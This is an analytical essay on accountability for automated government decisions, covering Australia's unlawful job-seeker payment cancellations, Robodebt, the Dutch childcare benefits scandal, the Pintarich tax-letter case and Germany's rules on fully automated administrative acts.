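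Until 8 April 2022, the law left no choice at that last step. If a job seeker had persistently failed to meet her obligations and had no reasonable excuse, section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 said that the Secretary, the head of the department, "must" impose the penalty. An amendment then replaced "must" with "may". The government's explanatory memorandum explained that officials should be able to spare someone a penalty that "will have no practical effect or is otherwise not the appropriate response". For example, a job seeker might miss a morning appointment but turn up later the same day.

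The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how the agencies then handled cancellations. An officer at Services Australia considered whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse and recorded the answer. If the answer was no, the computer cancelled the payment at once. The program had no step for deciding whether cancellation was appropriate, and the officers did not consider that question. Until 8 April, the law had required cancellation after such a finding. The agencies did not change the software or the procedure when that requirement ended.

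### How many people

The department counts 964 people and 985 cancellations between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, when it stopped the cancellations. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* gives the number of people as 9,642, almost certainly by mistake, since the Ombudsman's text has a footnote mark "2" straight after "964".

The missing discretion affected 964 people. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, gave a total of 1,009 because it added 45 people who lost their payments later under a different provision, section 42AM. That provision applies to people who do not re-engage with employment services within four weeks of being told to, and the department paused it too, on 24 September 2024. Deloitte's independent review of the software, *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), lists 45 cancellations in the last three months of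 2024, probably for the same people.

The 964 people affected were a small share of the roughly 640,000 who had such obligations each month in late 2024, but the burden fell unevenly. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) records that First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with about 16% of people using the employment service. About a quarter of the 964 had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy.

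### Who knew, and when

The department's officials drafted the amendment to bring the statute into line with existing practice. The policy team assumed that the department's lawyers knew how the automated process worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording implied. The department later told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that nobody had considered the legal effect on automated cancellations.

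Services Australia came closest to catching the problem. On 23 April 2021, while the bill was still a draft, it asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. It met with the department four days later. The department then wrote that it expected no changes to policy or process and understood that Services Australia had found no effects on its own work. The investigators saw no further concerns from Services Australia and no record of how it had reached that view. The government introduced the bill a month later.

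Both agencies had quality checks, but these mostly examined the content of officers' decisions or tested the software against its own business rules. The investigators could not confirm that the department's tests compared the software with the statute. Services Australia checked whether legislation supported decisions, but assumed that the automatic step was lawful.

Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023 while advising the department on something else. The department took almost six weeks to formally request advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024 without a public announcement, and briefed the Ombudsman's office in late November. The unlawful practice had lasted nearly 27 months, and the department had known of the risk for almost ten of them. The department's web page and Information Age both date the realization to July 2024,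 which makes the response look much faster than it was.

The Ombudsman found that the department knew enough to stop the cancellations once it had the draft advice, and that by waiting it made job seekers bear the risk that the department was wrong. He did not fault it for failing to stop them in September 2023, when the risk was still uncertain.

### Applying the questions

In April 2022 Parliament removed the single correct answer. For the framework's other faults, the rules determined the right result, so a programmer could correct the code and a clerk could identify the people owed money. Two coding errors kept job seekers in the Penalty Zone too long and affected an estimated 1,165 people. The department found the earlier one in 2020. The repair introduced a new error, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people. Another error started a 28-day period from the wrong event and gave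 people two fewer days to get back in touch.

Nobody could work out the right result for the 964 in this way. The department checked its records and repaid people if the original decision had overlooked relevant information in them. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 people, averaging about $1,440, or roughly four weeks' benefit. It asked others for evidence of illness, violence, unstable housing or transport problems at the time, in some cases more than three years earlier. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this unfair because job seekers had to reconstruct their past circumstances to remedy the agencies' mistake. An official who had exercised the discretion at the time would normally have recorded her reasons.

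Before a cancellation took effect, the officer could prevent it only by accepting an excuse. The amendment had given decision-makers a wider power, but the procedure left them no opportunity to use it. Officers often had little information even for judging excuses. In the interviews investigators observed, the provider's notes were minimal and generic, and the outcome depended heavily on how well the job seeker could speak up for herself.

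The Secretary had the power to stop all the cancellations, and Australian law treats a computer's decisions under this Act as the Secretary's own. The Secretary can therefore be held answerable, but was not considering individual cases. A job seeker could ask for a review afterwards, which her letter mentioned in small print. The only reason the letter gave was that she had no reasonable excuse, but that no longer settled whether she should lose her payment. On this evidence, the cancellations were both process errors and decisions nobody owned.

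The duty to know was split between the policy team, the lawyers and Services Australia, and the Ombudsman criticized all of them. This is the problem of many hands, but it describes only part of the period. After March 2024 the department had legal advice and a Secretary who could halt the cancellations, so the decision to let them continue had an owner, even though nobody owned the individual results.

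Correct code could have fixed only part of the problem. A better program would have stopped after the officer's finding and prompted for a decision on whether to cancel, but somebody would still have had to make that decision. The department's repairs have followed this division. DEWR explains that on 26 October 2026 it resumed cancellations under section 42AM, after correcting the dates, and suspensions for people who refuse suitable work. Cancellations under section 42AF(2) remain paused. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the Secretary, Simon Duggan, wrote in August 2026 that he expected them to resume in the first quarter of 2027, with human involvement in key parts of the process. The government has set aside $44 million, largely for human decision-makers, according to The Point (2026).

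Even after those repairs, someone has to defend the rule itself. In *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) objected that the resumed cancellations happen "without human oversight". Counting the four weeks correctly does not answer that objection, and neither does better training. It is up to ministers and Parliament to decide whether someone should lose her income for missing a deadline, and whether a person should look at her case first.

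A named owner may still not act. The same 2022 Act required the Secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards covering fairness, bias, privacy and transparency in online employment services, but set no deadline. Officials drafted one, then delayed it after the royal commission on Robodebt so that it would match a wider government policy. DEWR consulted the public on a new draft in September 2026. When it last reported on the framework, more than four years after the Act, it was still considering the responses.

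### A wrong rule for seventeen years

From about 2003 to December 2020, Services Australia unlawfully divided people's wages between benefit fortnights, according to Austaxpolicy's summary of the Ombudsman's second investigation into the practice. This practice, called income apportionment, matters because benefits depend on how much a person earns in each fortnight.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a benefit pays up to $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. A woman's payslip covers two fortnights, but she did all the work in one, and the law counts her wages in the fortnight when she did the work.

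| Wages on the payslip | Benefit lost if all of it counts in one fortnight | Benefit lost if the agency splits it evenly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $600 | $225 | $150 |
| $2,000 | $500 | $850 |

Splitting the smaller wage leaves her $75 better off, and the agency may later demand that money back. Splitting the larger one costs her $350, because she loses most of her benefit twice instead of all of it once. An agency cannot correct this kind of mistake with a flat payment to everybody. It needs to know when each person worked, which may mean finding payslips from many years ago.

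The law did fix a correct answer here, so this was a process error, even if the computer's arithmetic was perfect. Testing the software against the agency's instructions would not have revealed the error, because the instructions were wrong. Even if an officer had owned the decision, with full authority to change the debt and a duty to explain it, she could have reconsidered it and still confirmed the wrong figure by following the agency's reading of the law. Unlike in the compliance framework, where nobody asked the right question about each case, the agency asked it here but applied the wrong rule.

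After the practice ended in 2020, someone still had to decide which old debts to reopen and how much proof to demand. That was a policy decision, unlike the original process error, which any competent lawyer could identify. The Ombudsman found that Services Australia and the Department of Social Services should have made more progress, given how long they had known about the problem. He recommended that they develop a comprehensive plan for people with wrongly calculated debts or payments, and they accepted all eight of his recommendations.

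### Is a missing owner just another process error?

A critic could argue that there is no real distinction, because every decision nobody owns is a process error in the design of the organization. On this view, if nobody could change a decision or had to justify it, whoever designed the organization failed to give someone that job. The agency can correct this much as it corrects a line of code, by writing a job description, adding a step to the software and training the staff.

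The Australian case somewhat supports this argument. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended, among other remedies, a written guide to who must check automated systems when the law changes, and the department has since agreed a protocol on this with Services Australia. Jiang and Naumov's work on second-order responsibility also supports the argument, because they look for the person responsible for a gap.

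The critic is right that the 964 cancellations involved a process error. Parliament had provided for a discretion, so having nobody to exercise it was a departure from the law. But a different statute could provide that a formula settles the matter and that no official may depart from it. An agency that applies such a formula correctly has made no error of law or fact, yet a claimant may still find nobody who can change the result or has to defend it. The critic can call this a process error only by judging the agency against a standard of good organization that the law does not contain. There may be good arguments for that standard, but whoever adopts it is choosing to add a requirement rather than correcting a mistake.

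The remedies also have different effects. Correcting a date gives all claimants the right result, even if nobody explains it to them. Appointing a decision-maker gives them someone who must answer for the decision, but that person still has to work out what to decide. An official with real discretion cannot look up in a manual whether this job seeker's eighth failure deserves four weeks without money. She has to weigh the circumstances and give reasons that other people may reasonably reject.

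An agency that treats both faults as process problems is likely to send both to its programmers and trainers, who can make the software follow the rule but usually have no authority to decide that the rule is too harsh. The critic's argument is more useful against a manager who says that a harm was nobody's decision. If her job included deciding who should handle such cases, she has to explain why she assigned them to no one.

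## Who answered for Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal harmed large numbers of people, yet no official has gone on trial for either. Inquiries in both countries have published unusually detailed evidence of who knew what, enough to test whether nobody was responsible or whether the people responsible mostly escaped the consequences.

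### How Robodebt invented debts

From 2015 to 2019 Australia's Department of Human Services, now Services Australia, searched for benefit recipients who had under-reported their wages. Recipients had told the department what they earned each fortnight, because their benefit depended on it. The tax office could supply each person's total wages for the year. The department's software divided that total by 26, treated the result as the person's wage in every fortnight, and compared it with what they had reported.

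Suppose a woman earns $1,500 a fortnight from July to December, then loses her job and claims a benefit from January to June, reporting everything correctly. The benefit falls by 60 cents for every dollar she earns above $150 a fortnight.

| | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual wage per fortnight | $1,500 | $0 |
| Averaged wage per fortnight | $750 | $750 |
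| Benefit supposedly overpaid per fortnight | None, as she was not claiming | 60% of ($750 − $150) = $360 |
| Total debt | $0 | $4,680 |

She owes nothing, but the formula produces a debt of $4,680. Averaging understates her wages in the first half of the year, but this doesn't help her because she was not claiming then. The method works for people who earn the same amount all year, but many people on benefits do not. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the royal commission, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it suits students especially badly because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

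The department asked her to prove she had not under-reported her income. If she didn't, it demanded the money. Some of the debts went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so a person might need payslips more than five years old from an employer that had since closed.

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer usually contacted the recipient, looked for information from other sources such as employers, and averaged the annual income figure only as a last resort. Under the new scheme, the computer averaged the figure whenever the recipient did not supply the information, without an officer looking for it first. The planners expected 866,857 of these checks to save about $1 billion.

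### Who had the legal advice

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) traces what officials did with that advice.

In February 2015 Human Services sent a brief on the scheme to Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services. The royal commission later interpreted the brief as a warning that averaging would need new legislation. Morrison authorized further work. A week later Mark Withnell, who managed compliance at Human Services, told two Social Services officials that the revised plan would not use averaging, and he deleted the reference to averaging from the proposal. On 25 March the cabinet's budget committee approved a document that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal doubts.

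By then, however, both officials knew that the plan did involve averaging. They had come to believe that it was no different in principle from what compliance officers had long done by hand, and that it therefore needed no new law.

The doubts returned in January 2017, when the scheme was widely reported in the news and the Commonwealth Ombudsman began to investigate. Human Services lawyers drafted a note on averaging and considered asking the government's own law firm for advice, but waited for their "client", the compliance managers, to ask for it. Lisa Carmody, one of the lawyers, said in evidence that "you didn't go off your own bat" and prepare advice that nobody had requested. But the department's chief lawyer, Annette Musolino, recommended a legal review of the whole process. Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary in charge, had worried that outside advice might "scare the horses",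 and in effect turned the recommendation down.

Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, left the 2014 advice out of the department's first response to the Ombudsman. The department then sent the advice with a misleading explanation that it concerned a different proposal. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. Human Services kept averaging income until the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told it in September 2019 that parts of the process were unlawful.

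### Tribunals and courts

From early 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions on their merits, ruled for claimants in individual Robodebt cases, finding that an averaged income could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal. Because the rulings were unpublished and each bound the department only in that case, it could comply with them and keep averaging other claimants' incomes.

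When Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department reduced it to zero and then argued that there was nothing left to decide. In November 2019 the government conceded a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and the court declared that the department had no proper basis for her debt.

A class action over Robodebt led to a 2021 settlement that included $112 million in interest and legal costs, and court declarations that some of the decisions were not validly made, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The government did not admit liability. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the settlement, called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" and thought its flaw should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials. But he saw little evidence that they had known it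 was unlawful, and he preferred to believe it was a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy.

### Two commissions and six people

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had much more evidence because it could summon ministers and officials and obtain their emails. In a sealed chapter of its report, it referred six people to the anti-corruption commission, which took almost three years to resolve the referrals. The anti-corruption commission first decided to take no action. Its inspector then found that the Commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and a retired High Court judge, Geoffrey Nettle, reconsidered the referrals. The anti-corruption commission began its investigation in April 2025 and published its findings in March 2026.

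| Person and role | Royal commission, 2023 | Anti-corruption commission, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mark Withnell, compliance manager at Human Services | Knew that the cabinet document left out averaging and did nothing to correct it | Corrupt conduct: he deliberately misled Social Services officials, but may not have meant to mislead the cabinet |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary of Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Corrupt conduct, for the same reason |
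| Catherine Halbert, senior official at Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief lawyer at Human Services | Dishonestly held back advice that averaging was unlawful | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, secretary of Human Services | Had a knowing part in misleading the cabinet committee, and blocked legal advice and a consultants' report | No corrupt conduct: there was too little evidence that she stopped the legal advice |
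| Scott Morrison, minister for social services | Did not make sure that the scheme was lawful, and gave untrue evidence | No corrupt conduct: he relied on his department, as ministers have to |

The commissions disagreed most about Morrison. The royal commission thought the earlier brief should have prompted him to ask why the final document no longer mentioned a need for legislation. The anti-corruption commission replied that the scheme was one of 51 proposals in his budget submission, and that if he had asked, officials would probably have told him that they now understood the plan better and that it was lawful. It accepted that a minister is "ultimately responsible" for a defective proposal, but not necessarily because of any personal failing. Morrison welcomed the outcome in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026).

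Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face trial on this evidence. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer them to prosecutors because it concluded that it could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt without their own admissions. The commission's power to compel answers produced the fullest explanation of Robodebt, but prosecutors cannot use those answers against the witnesses who gave them.

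The commission cleared the other four only of corruption. It agreed with many of the earlier report's criticisms of "serious maladministration" and pointed out that maladministration is often not corrupt. Officials can also fail in their duties without lying. Mulgan (2024), in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, puts major responsibility for the illegality on the heads of in-house legal divisions, who did not pass on their staff's doubts, and on senior leaders who did not press for advice.

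In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times in their work on Robodebt. It named Campbell and Renée Leon, her successor at Human Services. Officials who still worked for the government received reprimands, fines or demotions, but the commission could not impose penalties on those who had left.

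### What Australia paid

Doraisamy (2021) reported in *Robodebt class action settlement approved* that the government had refunded $751 million by the time of the first settlement. The additional $112 million came to less than $300 each for nearly 400,000 people.

The royal commission's evidence made a stronger claim possible. The claimants appealed against their own settlement in September 2024, and a year later the government agreed to pay another $475 million, as Attorney-General Rowland announced in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*. The amended case included misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to it. Justice Jonathan Beach approved the deal in June 2026. The summary at the start of his judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes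 Robodebt as a "fiasco in public administration".

About 125,000 people had registered for the Robodebt settlement, so the average payment is $3,800 before any deductions. Robodebt has cost the government more than $2.4 billion in total, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Claimants can choose a fixed payment, due between October 2026 and March 2027, or an individual assessment, for which payments should start in mid-2028 (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*). The company that funded the class action has gone to the appeals court over the payout, Caulfield reported in August (*Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

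### The Dutch all-or-nothing rule

The Dutch state pays most of working parents' childcare costs, and the parents pay the rest. The benefits branch of the tax authority pays the benefit in advance and checks the claim afterwards. For years, if parents could not prove that they had paid their full share, the agency decided that they had been entitled to nothing and demanded the whole year's benefit back.

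A parent with childcare costs of €12,000 might receive a benefit of €10,000 and have to pay the other €2,000 herself. If she could prove that she had paid only €1,800 of her share, the all-or-nothing rule required her to repay the full €10,000. If the agency had instead reduced the benefit in proportion to the costs she met, she would have owed about €167. The agency also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and it refused them an affordable repayment plan.

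It is hard to say who chose this rule. Parliament passed the benefits legislation in 2005, and MPs demanded a tougher line on fraud in 2013 after a Bulgarian gang collected Dutch benefits. The tax authority read the legislation strictly, and the Council of State, whose judicial division is the highest court for these disputes, upheld that reading for years.

In October 2019 the judges changed their position and held that the agency could reduce a benefit in proportion. They did so without a new statute, which suggests that they could have done it earlier. In 2021 the division reviewed its rulings and concluded that it had kept to the strict approach for too long, and its president apologized to the parents.

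### The risk model and the use of nationality

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score claims for the risk of error or fraud, and staff examined those with the highest scores. Between 2016 and 2018 the model used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as an input, although foreign parents living lawfully in the country could also claim the benefit. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the staff who received high-scoring claims had no information about why the scores were high.

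Some parents came under suspicion because of decisions made by people rather than by the model. In 2014 a fraud team investigating a childcare agency in Eindhoven had the benefit stopped for more than 200 of the agency's customers, treating the parents as suspects because they used it. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly in this case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. In December 2024 she became the junior minister in charge of repairing the damage.

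### A resignation and no prosecution

A Dutch parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in public in November 2020. A month later it reported an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed the cabinet, the tax authority, Parliament and the administrative courts. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. Lodewijk Asscher, a former minister for social affairs, gave up the leadership of the Labour Party, and Eric Wiebes, who had overseen the tax authority, left government at once. Rutte stayed on as caretaker, won the election in March and led the next government.

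The Dutch finance ministry asked prosecutors to look into possible discrimination and extortion by the tax authority. In January 2021 they decided not to open a criminal investigation, because the tax authority is part of the state, which Dutch law protects from prosecution, and because they saw no sign that individual officials had committed these crimes. They considered the affair a matter for politics. A full parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy reported in February 2024 and concluded that all three branches of the state had been blind to people and to the law.

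Compensation has been slow, and its cost runs to billions of euros. Since December 2020, each parent recognized as a victim has been entitled to at least €30,000, and those who lost more can claim more. By 2025, almost 70,000 people had applied and the authorities had recognized over 40,000 of them as victims, but many parents with larger losses were still waiting for a final settlement.

### Was responsibility missing?

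| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who explained? | Ministers and officials, in public at the royal commission and in private at the anti-corruption commission | Ministers and officials before parliamentary committees; the judges in a review of their own rulings |
| Who was judged? | The government in court; six people by two commissions; 12 officials under the code of conduct | The cabinet, Parliament, the tax authority and the courts by parliamentary committees; the tax authority by the data protection authority |
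| Who was punished? | Officials still in their jobs, with reprimands, fines and demotions | The tax authority, with a fine; ministers lost office |
| Who paid? | The Australian government | The Dutch state |

The culpability gap was the least real of the four gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish. The relevant people could have known what was wrong, and several had been warned in writing. Some Australian compliance staff honestly believed that averaging was lawful. But the anti-corruption commission listed their branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law and its failure to involve the department's lawyers properly among the main factors behind Withnell's misconduct. The commission thought competent independent advice would very likely have stopped the scheme, at least until Parliament had changed the law. Someone who could have asked a lawyer has much less excuse than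 the programmer in Matthias's argument, because nobody could have told the programmer what the machine would do.

The Dutch judges are harder to assess. They knew what the rule did to parents and believed the law required it. They changed their minds in 2019, which shows that another reading was available. That is a reason to criticize them, but it does not come close to showing bad faith.

There was a gap in public accountability for as long as the two governments were collecting the money. In Australia, the cabinet committee approved a document that lacked the crucial facts, the Ombudsman relied on a misleading account, and tribunal members could not make their rulings apply beyond a single case. In the Netherlands, parents who asked for their files received pages officials had blacked out. Both countries had forums for holding officials to account, but these lacked the information they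 needed until journalists, claimants' lawyers and a few MPs had spent years extracting it.

Active responsibility was missing too. Human Services' lawyers waited for a question that managers had reasons not to ask. Dutch officials could cite the judges' approval of the rule, and the judges could cite the statute.

The rules for punishing individuals may make this gap worse. An official who never asks for legal advice leaves much less proof of what she knew than one who asks and ignores it, so not asking can be safer where a penalty depends on showing dishonesty. Misfeasance is a partial remedy because reckless indifference is enough to establish it, and codes of conduct can cover carelessness. In Australia, though, taxpayers funded the settlement, and the code had little force against officials who had already retired.

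### The rule or the software?

Robodebt's income averaging was simple division that a clerk could have done by hand. The Dutch model was more complicated, but people chose to include applicants' nationality as an input and decided what would happen to the families it flagged.

In both countries, the rule for calculating debts caused most of the harm. Under the Dutch all-or-nothing rule, the parent who could not account for €200 would have owed €10,000 even if the risk model had been flawless. If the rule had been proportional, the actual risk model would still have exposed a foreign parent to unfair scrutiny, which is a serious wrong in itself, but it would have cost her about €167 instead of her savings. In Australia, perfect code would have made no difference, since the code already did what the department wanted.

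The software mattered more to Robodebt than this suggests, because it let the government apply the rule with little staff time. Officers had averaged incomes before, but only after looking for better evidence, which limited how many people they could pursue. The projected savings depended on skipping that search. A compliance officer who phoned the woman's old employer would have learned in a few minutes that she had stopped working there in December.

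## When a computer's output counts as an administrative decision

Courts declared that some Robodebt decisions were not validly made. Such a declaration makes sense only if the department had decided something. Usually nobody disputes this, but a computer can send a letter that reads like a decision when no official has made one. A court then has to determine whether the letter counts as a decision before it can consider whether it was lawful.

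If an agency has decided in a person's favour, she can often rely on the decision, because an agency that has used a power in a case may not be free to use it again. If it has made no decision, it can reinstate a debt it had waived. A person who wants to challenge an outcome under Australia's main judicial review statute generally has to identify a final or operative decision. Without one, someone whose payment has stopped may have nothing to take to court.

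### A letter its sender had not read

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, concerned Joseph Pintarich, an Australian businessman who did not file his tax returns for 2010 to 2013 on time. In November 2014 the Tax Office sent him a bill for $1,156,787.72, made up of about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the Tax Office to waive all the interest, which the law allows in certain circumstances.

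The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart who could use this power in the Deputy Commissioner's name. He and Mr Pintarich spoke by phone in early December. Mr Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with", and he asked for that in writing to show his bank. Mr Celantano's note of the call records that he wanted the tax paid in full "whilst we consider the remission of general interest charge".

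Mr Celantano then keyed some details into one of the Tax Office's "hundreds of template letters". The computer produced a letter with the Deputy Commissioner's name at the bottom, agreeing to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015. The letter described this sum as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. It was about $17,000 more than the tax and $318,000 less than the whole bill. Mr Celantano had not read the letter before it went out, and he could not explain in court how the sentence about interest got into it. According to Woellner (2020) in *‘It is a bad look’*, the system had not let him proofread the final version.

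The ANZ Bank relied on the letter when it lent Mr Pintarich the money, and he paid on the due date. Meanwhile the Tax Office kept sending him statements showing a growing balance. In May 2015 it refused to waive most of the interest and demanded $344,604.90 within 14 days. In August it told him the December letter had been "issued in error". A year after the first refusal, it waived part of the interest, partly because the letter had led him to borrow.

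Pintarich argued that the Tax Office had already used its power in December 2014 and could not use it again. Both sides accepted that the later decision would be invalid if he was right. A single judge of the Federal Court of Australia ruled against him in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2017), and he then lost the appeal by two judges to one.

### Two elements, or the look of a decision

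All three appeal judges thought the letter naturally meant that $839,115.43 would settle everything. But Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that the Tax Office had not decided to waive the interest. They said such a decision needs both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and "an objective manifestation of that ...". The letter supplied the outward expression, but Mr Celantano had thought only about giving Mr Pintarich more time to pay. He also believed he could not waive so much interest because his limit was $75,000, although the law set no limit.

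The majority in *Pintarich* took their test from a 1999 refugee case. In that case, a tribunal member had signed his decision and handed it to the registry just before new submissions arrived, and the court had to decide whether it was already final. Nobody doubted that he had reached a conclusion. The majority applied the same wording to the opposite situation, in which a letter had been sent without anyone having reached a conclusion.

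There is a good argument for the majority's result. The statute lets the Commissioner waive this interest only if he is satisfied that certain grounds exist, such as special circumstances that make it fair. Nobody had considered any of these grounds, and it would be odd to lose more than $300,000 of public money because of a stray sentence in a template. The majority accepted that the outcome might look unfair and might make people unsure whether they can trust official letters, but replied that this type of situation was "unlikely to arise very often".

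Justice Kerr dissented. He would ask whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would regard the result as a decision. His example of something that would not qualify was a tax demand from a dog catcher. Mr Celantano had the authority and the file, and he was doing his job. If he had dictated a letter, received it back with the wrong text and signed it unread, nobody would deny that he had made a decision. Similarly, a court order is still an order when it fails to express what the judge intended.

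He also thought the Tax Office was being selective, since it treated the part of the letter about the payment date as a decision but not the part about interest. And he worried about the bank, which had lent the money on the same assurance and was not a party to the case.

Justice Kerr's approach is better, mainly because it does not bind the government to every misprint. A decision can exist and still be defective, and Australian law sometimes lets an agency treat a seriously flawed decision as having no effect and make it again. The Deputy Commissioner could have argued that this had happened in December 2014, but he chose not to. An agency that makes this argument has to identify a legal flaw, which the citizen can dispute, whereas the majority's rule only requires it to show what its own officer was thinking.

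At the appeal hearing, the judges asked Mr Pintarich whether he wanted to rely on contract or on estoppel, a doctrine that can stop someone going back on an assurance another person has acted on. He did, but they held it was too late because the Tax Office might have called different evidence at the trial. *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins, 2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018. A senior tax official then told a Senate committee that the letter was not a good look and promised that taxpayers would be able to rely on computer-generated letters in future.

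### Three harder cases

Suppose a benefits computer rejects a claim and sends the refusal without any official seeing the file. On the majority's test, the agency seems not to have made a decision, because nobody reached a conclusion about the claim. The agency could reply that its officials did their thinking when they approved the system, but they were considering claims in general, and the majority looked for a conclusion on the particular application. The application would then still be open, and the claimant's best course might be to ask a court to make the agency decide it.

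A court would probably avoid that result. The majority called their test a general statement that might not fit every issue, and discussed a Western Australian case that it does not fit. Two organizers had each applied to hold a beach polo tournament at the same place on the same day, and the local council granted one application. The court held that the council had thereby refused the other, whether or not anyone had thought about refusing it. A judge who wanted to hear a challenge to an automated refusal could follow that case.

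*Liable, but Not in Control* uses the term "quasi-automation" for a process in which an official merely rubber-stamps whatever the computer proposes. An official who clicks through sixty refusals in ten minutes has reached a conclusion of a sort, that the computer is probably right, but has done none of the "deliberation, assessment and/or analysis" that the trial judge in Mr Pintarich's case wanted. The official's click may still satisfy the appeal judges' looser test. The stricter test would perversely let an agency escape a decision it regretted by proving that its own official had been careless. The main witness to what the official was thinking would also be the official, who works for the agency.

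Language models raise the original problem again. A tax officer might decide to give someone six more months to pay, ask a model to draft the letter, and send it unread, when the model has added that no interest will be due. Under the majority's test, the taxpayer could rely on the extra time but not on the interest waiver, even though he cannot tell which of them the officer decided to grant. If the model had instead stated the outcome correctly but invented the reasons, there would be a decision under either approach, and the invented reasons would be relevant to whether it was valid.

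The Tax Office could have checked its template letters in advance, but it cannot do the same for sentences a language model has yet to write. Woellner predicted in 2020 that disputes like Mr Pintarich's would become more common as the Tax Office automated its work. Language models make it harder to share the majority's confidence.

### Statutes that supply an author

Parliament can remove the need to find a mental process by providing that a computer's output counts as the decision of an official or agency. Justice Kerr cited such a provision in the Business Names Registration Act 2011. Huggins cites a journalist's 2017 count of 29 provisions across 11 federal agencies that let computers decide on behalf of the responsible officer. The statutes behind Australia's benefit cancellations and Britain's universal credit work similarly.

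The official named in the statute then counts as the author of the decision, even if she has never heard of the case. This solves the problem of fully automated refusals, because the claimant has a decision and knows whom to challenge. But the statute cannot replace human judgment. If the law also requires an official to weigh the circumstances, the decision counts as hers even though nobody weighed them, as happened with the cancellations that affected 964 Australian job seekers.

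A provision like this might not have helped Mr Pintarich. The computer that produced his letter was meant to set out what Mr Celantano had agreed, not to decide about interest. A court could hold that a provision on decisions made by computers does not apply when a computer misstates a decision.

### Germany's section 35a

Langer observes in *Decision-making power and responsibility in an automated administration* (2024) that AI attracts public authorities because it promises greater accuracy and efficiency. But since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedures Act has allowed an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. A margin of judgement is room to assess whether the facts meet a vague standard, such as a candidate's suitability for a post, with only limited review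 by the courts.

According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer's *Germany* (2026), the section is meant to make clear that fully automated decisions exist in law, to limit them, and to let the legislature rather than the administration choose which procedures are suitable. The few examples so far include broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration.

German scholars have debated an objection much like the one on which Mr Pintarich lost his case. An administrative act is supposed to contain a declaration of intent, and a machine has no intent. Jan Ziekow, a specialist in administrative law, answers that German law doesn't always require such a declaration. When an authority lets a deadline pass, a statute may treat the permit as granted, although no official has decided to grant it. Other scholars point out that a red traffic light is an administrative order in German law, although no official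 decides to stop each driver.

Section 35a does not exactly match what computers can do. A statute may make the outcome depend on the "prevailing public interest", a test that leaves the authority no discretion but that no ordinary program can apply. Some scholars would therefore read the section as excluding such cases, though Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find no support for this in its history. Conversely, an authority may formally have discretion but only one lawful choice in practice, and automation may then be permissible.

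Other German rules are looser. The tax and welfare codes allow full automation unless something about the case calls for an official, and a taxpayer can ask for one in a special section of the tax return. Bavaria's 2022 digital law drops the ban on automating discretionary decisions, but it requires authorities to check their algorithms regularly and to offer advice and hearings with a person.

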